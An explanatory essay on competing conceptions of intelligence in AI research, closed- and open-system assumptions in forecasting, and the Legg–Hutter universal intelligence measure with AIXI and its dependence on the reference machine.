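# Reductive and Holistic Conceptions of Intelligence in AI Research, and the Closed-System Assumptions Behind Them

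## The two conceptions of intelligence and where they disagree

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have no agreed definition of intelligence. The definition they work with, often without stating it, affects which tests they build, how they interpret the results and what they expect of future systems. Two broad conceptions compete. On the reductive conception, intelligence is one capacity within the system itself and can be measured on a single scale. On the holistic conception, intelligence consists of many capacities that depend on a body, an environment, a history and other agents, and no single scale can capture it. Researchers who forecast AI must separately decide how much of the outside world to include in their models.

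### One result, two readings

Current AI systems have uneven strengths and weaknesses, which researchers call "jagged intelligence". *Technical Performance* (2026), part of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, illustrates this with mathematics and clock reading. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It worked in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit. On ClockBench, which tests the reading of analog clocks, the best model was right about half of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

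The pairing is a little unfair because the two results belong to different models. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High as the best clock reader. But similar oddities appear within a single model family. An older table in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* lists Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL at 39.4% in its standard version and 14.4% in the version that reasons at length before it answers. The mistakes were also large. The Decoder reported that in an early round of the test, people were off by a median of 3 minutes and the best model by a median of one hour.

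Someone who holds the reductive conception sees a model that reads clocks poorly as a capable general system with a part missing. ClockBench offers the hypothesis that clock reading may require reasoning about images, while current models reason better in text. On the reductive view, more training should fill this gap. The best score rose from 39.4% in the older table to about 50% in 2026, which supports this view if the two rounds are comparable.

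People who hold the holistic conception doubt that the Olympiad score ever measured a general capacity. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes roughly this argument in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), where she connects language models' unhumanlike errors to their lack of a body, drives of their own and engagement with the world. On this view, a rising clock score may only mean that developers got better at making models pass clock tests.

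Scores alone won't settle the disagreement, but it would help to know how the gap closed. If clock reading improved as a by-product of general training, that favours one underlying capacity, whereas if it took clock-specific training data and gaps in related skills remained, that favours many. Even mathematics may be too broad to treat as a single ability. Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems, and he still saw no sign that language models beat all humans at every aspect of the subject. He had no precise account of which aspects they are good at, and he expected his remarks to date quickly.

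### Three questions that need separate answers

Each conception bundles answers to three questions, and the answers don't have to travel together.

Psychologists have long disputed whether intelligence is one capacity or many. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a general factor behind test scores, plus specific competences for particular tasks. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed seven "primary mental abilities", among them verbal fluency and perceptual speed. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) points out that the two theories fit together if general and specific abilities form a hierarchy. The choice between one capacity and many may therefore not be a clean one.

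Systems can be ranked on one scale without assuming that intelligence is a single thing, because anyone can average a set of test scores. In *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, for example, Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into an "Intelligence Index", on which OpenAI's Astra scores 53 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 51. The firm could compute this index even if the tests measured ten unrelated things. Psychologists can treat the g factor, the statistical factor that summarises how scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, in the same way. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls this the deflationary view, on which g is shorthand for a set of correlations and explains nothing by itself. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes the reverse combination,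 a view on which there is one optimal algorithm for intelligence but no single scale for ranking every system, because different systems may be optimal under different resource limits.

Another question is whether intelligence belongs to the system alone or to the system in its setting. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish whether the bearer of intelligence is an individual or a group from whether it should be measured alone or among others. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) test an individual model by itself. By their account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom differs on the bearer, since he counts firms, academic communities and even humankind as having collective intelligence. Yet he also asks what it would take for machines to match or outclass that intelligence, which presupposes some way of comparing amounts. Thurstone's position is nearly the opposite, with several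 capacities that all belong to one person.

Evidence on one of these questions often doesn't settle the others. If scores on every AI test rose and fell together, that would be a good reason to use one scale, a weaker reason to believe in a single capacity, and hardly any reason to think that a model keeps its abilities outside the tests.

### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg and colleagues call the two camps in AI research Intelligence Realism and Intelligence Pluralism. Realists hold that a single computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover this process, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that intelligence consists of several processes with no common measure, that each process can be understood only within the ecological and evolutionary setting that shaped it, and that comparing the "intelligence"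 of different systems is therefore impossible or meaningless.

Realism is close to the reductive conception and pluralism to the holistic one. The labels are slightly awkward because "realism" here combines the belief that intelligence is real with the belief that it is one thing. The authors grant that someone could hold the first belief without the second and think that intelligence is real but comes in several kinds.

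The desert ant makes the dispute concrete. It finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled, which works on featureless ground and would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are better guides. Pluralists conclude that no strategy is best everywhere. Realists reply that ants and humans solve one problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. To this pluralists answer that "path planning" is the analyst's label, and that ants and humans face different problems because they are different agents in different surroundings. (They accept that one can model each behaviour mathematically, and deny only that one framework unifies the models.)

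That last answer seems too strong. An ant that adds up distances and directions is doing what a ship's navigator does without landmarks, and the same arithmetic describes both. The ant example supports a more modest claim, that nobody can say how good a strategy is without saying where the agent will use it.

Few researchers explicitly endorse either conception, so Oldenburg and colleagues look for assumptions in researchers' methods and interpretations, and list the signs of each conception in a table. The version below paraphrases that table and omits the row on risk.

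| What to look at | Realist sign | Mixed sign | Pluralist sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of intelligence | One capacity; a search for universal algorithms | Variety, with common principles behind it | Several capacities with no common measure |
| Benchmarks | One total across domains | Scores per domain, plus an overall ranking | Separate tests and no total |
| Comparisons | One system is more intelligent than another | One system is more intelligent at a given task | Comparing across systems is a category error |
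| Larger models score higher | Convergence on general intelligence | Progress, with gaps | Better fit to particular benchmarks |
| Failures | Engineering problems that scale or data will fix | Some architectural, some fundamental | Basic mismatches and differences in kind |
| Preferred design | One general-purpose model | Modules | Specialised models |
| Success | Competence across domains | Skill at a task, with some transfer | An account of a specific cognitive phenomenon |

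Researchers have disagreed in the way the table's row on failures describes. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft took the competence of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in many fields as a sign of early general intelligence, and treated its trouble with planning as a missing component. Mitchell had already objected in 2021 to calling narrow advances "first steps" toward general intelligence. Borrowing a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, she likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a moon landing.

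This table describes research habits more reliably than it shows what researchers believe, so a single row shouldn't decide anyone's camp. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduces the "world's most intelligent and aligned model", which is easy to classify as a realist comparison, but a launch slogan is weak evidence of what a company's researchers believe. The other signs in the table are weak evidence too. A team may publish a total score because readers want one, for example. The account of mixed positions allows for this. A researcher might believe in one universal process and still test each domain separately because no workable universal measure exists yet. Another might believe in many forms of intelligence and break each one down into algorithms for analysis.

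Pothos and Widdows hold a mixed view. They trace the highest human achievements to language together with invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, and they think chatbots currently lack embodiment and, apparently, awareness. Their account includes the body, as in the holistic conception, but as one ingredient among several. A strict pluralist would say that the body changes what all the other ingredients are.

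### If every adaptation counts

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If intelligence means any cognitive strategy that lets a creature succeed in its environment, then every surviving species is intelligent in its own niche, and the term no longer distinguishes among them. They suggest that pluralists attend instead to how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is given its features and surroundings, and how innovative it is compared with others.

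This repair concedes something to the reductive conception, because "more dangerous than" and "more innovative than" are also comparisons between systems. Restricting them to a specific set of agents helps, but then it's hard to see why we couldn't compare intelligence in the same restricted way. The argument for banning all comparison is also shaky. Its premise is that a fair comparison must account for the exact pairing of agent and environment, which would leave us comparing the pair with itself. By that reasoning, nobody could compare two ants on the same patch of sand. The holistic conception is more plausible, and easier to test, when limited to the claim that comparisons hold within a stated setting and may fail when the setting changes.

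The reductive conception can become empty in a different way, by being circular. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite him for the complaint that researchers can validate intelligence tests only against other intelligence tests. A formal measure that adds up performance over many environments, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, avoids this circularity, but someone has to decide how much weight each environment gets.

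### What "holistic" covers

The holistic conception is a family of claims, and people who accept one of them often reject another. The usual names for them are:

- Embodied: what an agent can think and learn depends on the kind of body it has.
- Embedded: an agent relies on its surroundings to make its tasks manageable, so its performance changes with them.
- Enactive: cognition is the activity by which a living being maintains itself and makes sense of its surroundings.
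- Extended: tools and records outside the agent, such as a notebook, can be part of its thinking.
- Social: intelligence depends on other agents, and groups may have intelligence of their own.

If intelligence is only embedded, the agent still does all the thinking, and a tester could in principle list the settings that matter and measure the agent in each. If it is extended, a tester who takes away the notebook removes part of what is being tested. The enactive claim is the most demanding for AI because it ties cognition to being alive, so no robot arm would satisfy it.

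An emphasis on embodiment can go with a very conventional test. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should enter an average American home and make coffee there. This test requires a body, but it still assesses an individual machine. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review draws on two ideas from this family. She stresses that language models have no body and no desires, and she also presents the view of scholars who class these models with libraries, markets and the printing press, as social technologies through which people draw on what others know. The second idea could hold even if the first no longer did, because a robot with a rich sensory life might still be best understood as a social technology.

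### Two senses of "participatory"

The word "participatory" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Enactivists use it in the term "participatory sense-making", the claim that people interacting with each other create meaning that none of them could create alone. Experiments can provide evidence for or against this claim about how cognition works.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the public should have a say in what counts as intelligence. They treat "intelligent" as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "healthy". Calling behaviour intelligent is partly saying that it is desirable, so any definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI with the breadth of human ability), contains choices about what matters. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, which leaves out other kinds of work. A group led by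 Meredith Ringel Morris excludes physical tasks from its levels of AGI, although they are no harder to specify than mental ones. Many definitions also treat intelligence purely as skill in reaching given goals, so the ability to question a goal doesn't count.

The people who make these choices are mostly those who build the systems, so the authors want those affected to take part. They think openness about the choices isn't enough. They point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where developed nations supply 89% of the government reviews of the summary for policymakers, and where outsiders often lack the expertise to develop a real alternative to a value judgement even when it is disclosed. They have in mind citizens' assemblies and elected representatives, and say explicitly that they don't mean a referendum on every issue.

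The argument is persuasive about which tasks belong in a definition of intelligence. It doesn't settle whether abilities at those tasks are correlated, which no assembly can decide. It also doesn't support the holistic conception, because a well-informed public might want intelligence measured by one number, perhaps to hold companies to it.

### Closed and open systems

A closed system is a system, or a model of one, in which the listed variables fully determine the outcome. An open system's outcomes also depend on influences, variables or possibilities that the model does not list.

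A researcher can hold either conception of intelligence and assume either a closed or an open system. For example, a researcher can give an agent a single intelligence score, as in the reductive conception, and still place it in an open world where unforeseen things happen. A simulation that includes a body, a room and several companions reflects the holistic conception, but it is a closed system if the program specifies every variable.

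## What makes a model a closed system

Roy Bhaskar, the philosopher who founded critical realism, drew his account of closed systems from laboratory experiments. Physicists build set-ups in which one event reliably follows another, but outside the laboratory the regularity often disappears. Critical realists call settings that show such regularities closed and the rest open. Fleetwood retraces Bhaskar's argument in *The Critical Realist Conception of Open and Closed Systems*. If a law of nature were only a regularity, "whenever x happens, y happens", then nothing would govern events where the regularity breaks down. Bhaskar thought this absurd and concluded that laws describe tendencies, which keep acting even when other tendencies hide their effect. Gravity pulls on a falling leaf just as it pulls on a steel ball in a vacuum tube, although the leaf follows no regular path.

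The economist Tony Lawson used this argument against economic models. *On Open Systems* (Chick, 2004) describes Lawson's two conditions for closure. The extrinsic condition is that influences left out of the model must not vary with those in it. The intrinsic condition is that the model's parts keep the same nature and respond to the same stimulus in the same way, so the people in such a model are "neither creative nor erratic".

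Physicists use equipment to try to meet these conditions, while economists assume them in their models. Fleetwood's example is a labour supply function, $h = \beta_0 + \beta_1 w + \varepsilon$, in which hours of work $h$ depend on the wage $w$ plus a random error $\varepsilon$. He counts this as a closed system despite the error term, because the error only scatters results around a fixed average. Actual workers sometimes work more when wages rise and sometimes don't, a looser pattern that Lawson calls a "demi-regularity". In Lawson's view, economists who model an open world as if it were closed create a mismatch that they cannot fix by refining the model.

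The point about the error term applies to AI forecasts too. A range around a forecast usually shows how far results may scatter if the model is right. It doesn't cover the possibility that the forecaster left something out of the model, so even a forecast with wide error bars can come from a closed model.

### The trouble with the solar system

Critical realists use the solar system as their model case of a closed system. In *Critical realism in economics and open-systems ontology*, Mearman (2006) argues that it fails their own conditions for closure. Objects from interstellar space pass through it and the sun steadily loses mass, so strictly speaking neither condition holds. Astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead, so near-closure is evidently good enough for some purposes. Mearman's broader complaint is that critical realists sort systems into open and closed, ignore the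 degrees in between, and then reject "closed-systems methods" wholesale.

He also objects that they define openness only negatively. Mearman's *To what extent is Veblen an open-systems theorist?* traces this definition to their association of closure with experiment. If "open" just means "not closed", then a system with a leaky boundary and a system whose members learn from each other are both called open, although a forecaster would need to handle them differently.

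Fleetwood replies that the critical realist conception was never about systems. He says critical realists use "closed" for wherever a regularity occurs, and that some of his colleagues would happily drop the word. This is a fair defence of their consistency, but it makes their definition less useful for forecasting. If AI test scores rose steadily for five years, a critical realist could call that period closed, since Lawson allows for regularities that last a while. To forecast the sixth year, we would need to look at what produced the trend and whether it could change.

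### Six conditions for closure

Chick and Dow (2005), in *The meaning of open systems*, try to sort out these conflicting uses, and they treat the openness of the world separately from the openness of theories about it. They define closure by how a system is built, whatever pattern of events it produces. Sheila Dow had already drawn up a list of conditions in 2002, which Chick reproduces. In paraphrase, a system is closed if:

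- the theorist can identify all the relevant variables;
- its boundary is clear and fixed, so that everyone knows which variables the theory explains and which it takes from outside;
- only the specified outside variables affect it, and they do so in a known way;
- the relations between variables are either knowable or random;
- the components are separate from one another and their nature stays constant;
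- the theorist knows the structure that connects them.

A system that fails any of these conditions, even partly, is open to that extent. This partly answers Mearman's objection, because Dow pairs each condition with specific ways of failing it. The boundary may be leaky or unclear, or it may move, and an invention may change relationships. By contrast, AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, meets the boundary condition because its definition fixes the line between agent and environment in advance.

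### What a good fit can't prove

Some of the clearest work on this problem comes from geology. Governments wanted assurance that computer models of groundwater were correct before they buried nuclear waste. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can give that assurance. Verifying a model means demonstrating that it is true, which they think is possible only in a closed system, and natural systems are never closed.

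In one example, a writer promises, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, and a visitor finds that the writer isn't home. The visitor concludes that the promise was false, but then learns that the writer left because her mother had died. The statement was incomplete because it didn't allow for such circumstances. A visitor who finds the writer at her desk also can't conclude that it is raining, since she may have decided to work on a sunny day. In the same way, a match between a model's output and the data doesn't show that the model is right.

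Groundwater modellers face this problem in practice. They need to know how easily water moves through rock, which they usually measure in small samples, while the blocks in their models may be metres or kilometres across. They therefore adjust the uncertain values until the output matches the observations. Some split the data in two, tune the model on the first part, and call the comparison with the second part "verification". Oreskes and colleagues point out that the model usually fits the second part poorly and the modellers then adjust the values again, which makes this step more tuning. Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when they consult a test set too often. Even a model that fits all the data may contain two errors that cancel out, or one that is too small to notice over the recorded period but large over the much longer periods that matter for waste storage.

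Oreskes and colleagues overstate the logical part of their case. They derive it from the laws of symbolic logic, but a logician could say that the promise was false as worded and needed an extra condition. They also acknowledge that no general claim about the natural world can be certain, so no one can use the lack of verification to decide which models to distrust. Their observations about tuning are more useful, because they give a reason to trust a model less when its builders have adjusted it repeatedly to fit the past. They accept that evidence can confirm a model by degrees, and that more varied evidence confirms it better.

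In passing, they suggest that "many" AI models can't be verified either. They also recommend the word "bench-marking" for checking a computer's numerical solution against an exact mathematical one, because in surveying a benchmark is an accepted reference point whose absolute value nobody can know. That is a more modest meaning than the word often has in AI.

### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage limited his own theory of rational choice in this way in 1954. He meant it for small worlds, decision problems in which the decision-maker knows all the states, acts and consequences in advance. He summed up the theory's point of view with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposing view with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". His son quotes the passage in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). *Making decisions in large worlds*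 uses the proverbs as a test, calling a world small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are bridges you can't cross until you come to them.

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why Savage was so strict about where his theory could be used. Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another, and few people's first reactions are consistent. To reach consistency, people have to imagine what they would believe after each possible piece of news, look for contradictions and revise. Savage revised his own answers to a puzzle posed by the economist Maurice Allais when they turned out to be inconsistent. But this procedure requires going through everything that might happen, and Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory where that is impossible.

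A die makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose you have bet on three or lower and someone tells you that the result is odd. The probability that you have won is

$$P(\text{three or lower} \mid \text{odd}) = \frac{P(\text{three or lower and odd})}{P(\text{odd})} = \frac{2/6}{3/6} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The calculation works because all six faces were listed before the roll. If the dog eats the die, the formula gives no answer, since nobody assigned that event a probability. Binmore argues that after a real surprise, such as the financial crisis of 2007–2008, a sensible person rethinks the problem and may reverse earlier judgements. He considers Savage's theory as good a modelling tool as any, and rejects only the claim that it is the one rational way to decide everything.

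Binmore says that a game counts as a small world almost by definition, but chess is an awkward case. Its rules determine every legal position, so nothing is missing from the list, yet no player can look down every line of play before moving. For AI the difference matters, because more computing power helps a player to look further but doesn't by itself add a missing possibility to the list. (Some philosophers argue that algorithms can never escape small worlds, which is a stronger claim than Savage's.)

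### Which closures do harm

Chick's answer is to use closures that are "partial and provisional". Her example is John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936, a book about why unemployment persists. Keynes first takes investment as given, assumes that producers' short-term expectations come true, and shows that the economy can still settle below full employment. He then allows those expectations to be wrong. In later chapters he explains consumption, and then investment itself. Chick compares his closures to the partitions in a Japanese house, which people move to suit the needs of the day.

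She contrasts this with the economist Léon Walras, who built a model of exchange and then extended it to production. In exchange, most things are substitutes, and Walras treated wages simply as the price at which people trade labour for output. In production, wages are a cost to firms but also pay for most of what firms sell. A general wage cut can therefore reduce sales, which an economist who sees only the cost will miss. Keynes could relax his closures and keep his main result, whereas Walras's closure removed something his extended model needed.

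A closure does harm when relaxing it would change the answer. Theorists can't always identify these closures in advance, and Chick admits that choosing closures takes judgement and that a theorist can't prove the choice was good. Her evidence that closed models make people overconfident is weak. She repeats a suggestion that academics on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee favoured larger changes than the bankers did because they trusted the models more, but notes that a more careful study did not draw that conclusion.

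Dow and the economist Geoffrey Hodgson hold that any theory involves some closure. Fleetwood disagrees, arguing that a study of job seeking can ignore eye colour, or set gender aside to look at class first, without assuming that any event regularly follows another. On his definition of closure, he is right about explanations. But someone who forecasts what will happen by 2030 treats the causes they have listed as enough to determine the outcome, at least to within a range. Every forecasting model therefore involves some closure, and it makes little sense to reject one merely for being closed, without identifying a closure that changes the result.

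### Two other meanings of closure

"Closed system" also has a physical meaning. The Oxford English Dictionary, which Chick quotes, describes a material system whose total mass or energy stays constant. A data centre is open in this sense because it draws electricity and gives off heat. An analyst can still model it as a closed system by assuming that four listed variables determine its output.

Holists often use a third term, organizational closure, with approval. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, define it as a circular organization of causes through which living beings continuously produce and maintain the conditions of their own existence. For example, the chemicals in a cell make the membrane that holds them in. The cell also takes in food and expels waste, and its survival depends on surroundings that no biologist could list completely, so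 a system with organizational closure can still be open in both of the other senses. A holist can therefore consistently admire closure in organisms and object to closed models in economics.

Rubin and colleagues object that people confuse organizational closure with feedback loops and recursive algorithms. A thermostat uses feedback to control temperature, but it doesn't make its own parts. An AI system that writes code for its successor is also part of a feedback loop, but it doesn't produce the conditions of its own existence as long as people supply its chips and power stations. More controversially, Rubin and colleagues claim that no purely algorithmic description can fully capture organizational closure, though they accept that computers can simulate aspects of living things. The three meanings are distinct whether or not that claim is right.

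### A checklist for forecasts

Five questions cover most of what these writers ask of a model, and anyone can put them to a prediction about AI:

1. Which variables does the forecaster list?
2. What do they hold constant?
3. What could enter from outside?
4. Is the set of possible actions fixed?
5. Do other people or systems react?

The first three follow from Dow's and Lawson's conditions. The fourth comes from Savage, whose decision-maker must know every available act beforehand. The last comes from Dow's point that agents learn, which Chick applies to governments that are constantly surprised when people find ways around their policies.

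In a hypothetical example, a car insurer receives 1,000 claims a week, and in 2026 AI systems settle the simplest 300 without human help. That number has been rising by 150 a year, so a forecaster predicts that AI will settle 900 claims a week, or 90%, by 2030.

The forecaster lists only two variables, the year and the number of claims that AI can settle. They treat the yearly gain, the total number of claims and the mix of easy and hard claims as constants. Fixing the total is harmless, because if the number of claims of every kind rose by 10%, the share that AI can settle would still be 90%. Fixing the yearly gain is more doubtful, because the claims that remain each year are harder than those already automated. Equations for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the design of better AI systems, also contain constants that should be checked in this way.

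Opening the model to outside events can move the date later or earlier. A court might rule that a person must approve every refusal, which would push the date back. A new kind of AI system might also arrive and settle all 900 claims by 2028, which would bring it forward.

The forecaster assumes that the insurer can only pay, reduce or refuse a claim. Suppose the insurer starts selling policies that pay a fixed sum whenever a sensor in the car detects a crash, and 600 of the 900 simple claims disappear. AI then settles 300 of the remaining 400 claims, or 75%. The forecast has failed, although people handle the same 100 hard claims they would have handled if it had succeeded.

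Customers may also react, for instance by using AI to fake photographs of damage. If the fakes force staff to check half of the 900 simple claims, AI settles only 450 on its own, and the share is 45%. Of these closures, the assumption that customers will behave as before could well be the most harmful, and it's easy to overlook because nobody writes it down.

None of the five questions is about whether the forecaster thinks of intelligence as one capacity or many. The table shows how four forecasters might approach the same insurer.

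| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One scale of intelligence | Gives each AI system a single ability score and calculates the share of claims from it | Uses the same score, but expects fraud, court rulings or new policies to upset the calculation and revises the list of influences every year |
| Many capacities that depend on the setting | Simulates staff, customers, garages and AI systems that work together under rules that never change | Follows the real claims office and adds people, tools and rules to the account as they turn up |

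The simulation includes far more of the claims office than the ability score does, but it would still leave out the faked photographs if its programmer gave the customers no way to fake them. The forecaster whose open model uses only the single score might learn about them by phoning a fraud investigator.

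## Formal definitions that make intelligence one number

A forecaster who gives each AI system a single ability score needs a way to calculate it. Legg and Hutter (2007) made the best-known formal proposal in *Universal Intelligence*. They gathered definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and summarized what most of them share as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula turns this definition into a score that puts any agent, from a program that acts at random to a human being, on the same scale.

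The formula does not specify whether one capacity or many produce the score. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, regardless of its internal structure. Oldenburg and colleagues still class the measure as realist, because adding up results from different environments presupposes that the results are comparable.

### From a phrase to a formula

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's only goal is to collect reward. This goal can cover many different tasks because the environment determines what earns a reward, which could be winning a game or solving a puzzle.

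In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one, because exactly one head comes up half of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

Comparing agents over time is harder. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. Someone would then have to choose the rate, and Legg and Hutter wanted one definition without adjustable settings. They instead consider only environments that never pay out more than 1 in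 total. The value of an agent $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is then its expected total reward:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

For instance, if a correct guess in round $k$ of the coin game earned a reward of $2^{-k}$, always guessing one head would have a value of 1/2, and always guessing two heads would have a value of 1/4. The preference for early rewards over late ones remains, but it is now built into each environment.

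Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers, followed by 58, but we prefer the simpler rule.

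To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A very short program can print a trillion zeros, whereas a long random string usually has no short program. The length depends on the computer that runs the program, so the definition has to name a reference machine, an idealised computer that can simulate every other. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which makes the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. An environment that needs a 10-bit program counts for about a thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits for about a millionth. The agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its values:

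$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Under this formula, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. It does well in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and fails in nearly all the others. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can calculate $K$ in general. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. An approximate test could generate environments at random and average an agent's results over them. The definition is therefore still usable, but any published score would be an estimate.

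### AIXI, the agent with the top score

The measure grew out of AIXI, Hutter's earlier model of an ideal agent, which gets the highest possible score. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice of action in cycle $k$ as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

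Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, $U$ is the reference machine, $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$, and $m$ is the last cycle that counts.

The formula is easier to follow from right to left. AIXI treats each program as a hypothesis about the world, keeps those that would have produced exactly what it has observed so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It uses these programs to work out how the world might respond to each possible action, what AIXI would do next, and so on up to cycle $m$. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

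Legg and Hutter illustrate the need for planning with a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for no reward, and in any given cycle sliding down earns sixteen times the reward of resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will never choose to climb. AIXI considers all future rewards, which is one reason no real computer could run it.

### How the weights can decide the winner

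Suppose that there are only three environments, and that agents A and B have these values in them:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.650 |

A is slightly more intelligent than B with the first set of weights, but reversing the weights gives B more than twice A's score, although neither agent has changed. The example is simplified, since the real sum covers infinitely many environments and a real machine would not give such round weights. But changing the reference machine can shift weights in this way. The first set corresponds to shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the second to 3, 2 and 1 bits.

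Kolmogorov complexity is usually robust to a change of reference machine. Any reference machine can run another machine's programs through a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to the complexity. A 100-bit translator hardly matters when the complexity of a trillion-bit file is being measured. In universal intelligence, however, complexity appears in the exponent of an environment's weight, so 100 extra bits can change that weight by a factor of $2^{100}$.

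Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as both machines were simple. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how large the effect can be if someone chooses the machine badly or maliciously.

In their main construction, Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and define a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but pays zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They build a reference machine on which this world has a very short program, so AIXI starts out nearly certain that it lives there. In one version, AIXI gives this world a probability of about 99%. It then expects a reward of less than 0.01 if it departs from the policy, so it follows the policy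 as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Its observations can't correct this belief, because the world looks normal to an agent that follows the policy.

Suppose that the task is to predict a sequence of bits and that the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI will stick to this policy and do worse than someone who tosses a coin. Leike and Hutter derive three general results:

- For any version of the intelligence measure, some reference machine makes AIXI score as close to the minimum as you like.
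- For any given AIXI, there is a version of the measure on which it scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a version of the measure on which it scores almost as high as possible.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". They also prove that agents can't be ranked without the weights by checking whether one does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. No agent ever meets this standard against another, because for every policy some environment rewards it and punishes the alternatives.

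These results rely on contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural, so they don't refute Legg and Hutter's expectation that simple machines would mostly produce similar assessments of capable agents. But we lack a principled way to say which machines are natural. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find one based on how easily machines can simulate each other, but the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard.

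The formula puts all agents on one scale, but only after someone has picked the reference machine. The choice matters most when two systems are good at different things. If model X beats model Y on every task anyone cares about, almost any sensible weighting will rank X first. Current AI systems are so uneven that their ranking could well depend on the weights.

### No free lunch

Giving every environment the same weight, instead of favouring simple ones, is impossible when there are infinitely many environments and can make learning useless when there are finitely many. Suppose that you see the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and have to guess the third. If you always guess that the third bit will match the second, you are right for four of the eight possible sequences (000, 011, 100 and 111). If you always guess that it will differ, you are right for the other four. Any other rule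 also gets four right.

This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. In their version for search problems, any two methods that never check the same option twice do equally well on average over all possible problems, weighted equally, so a method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others.

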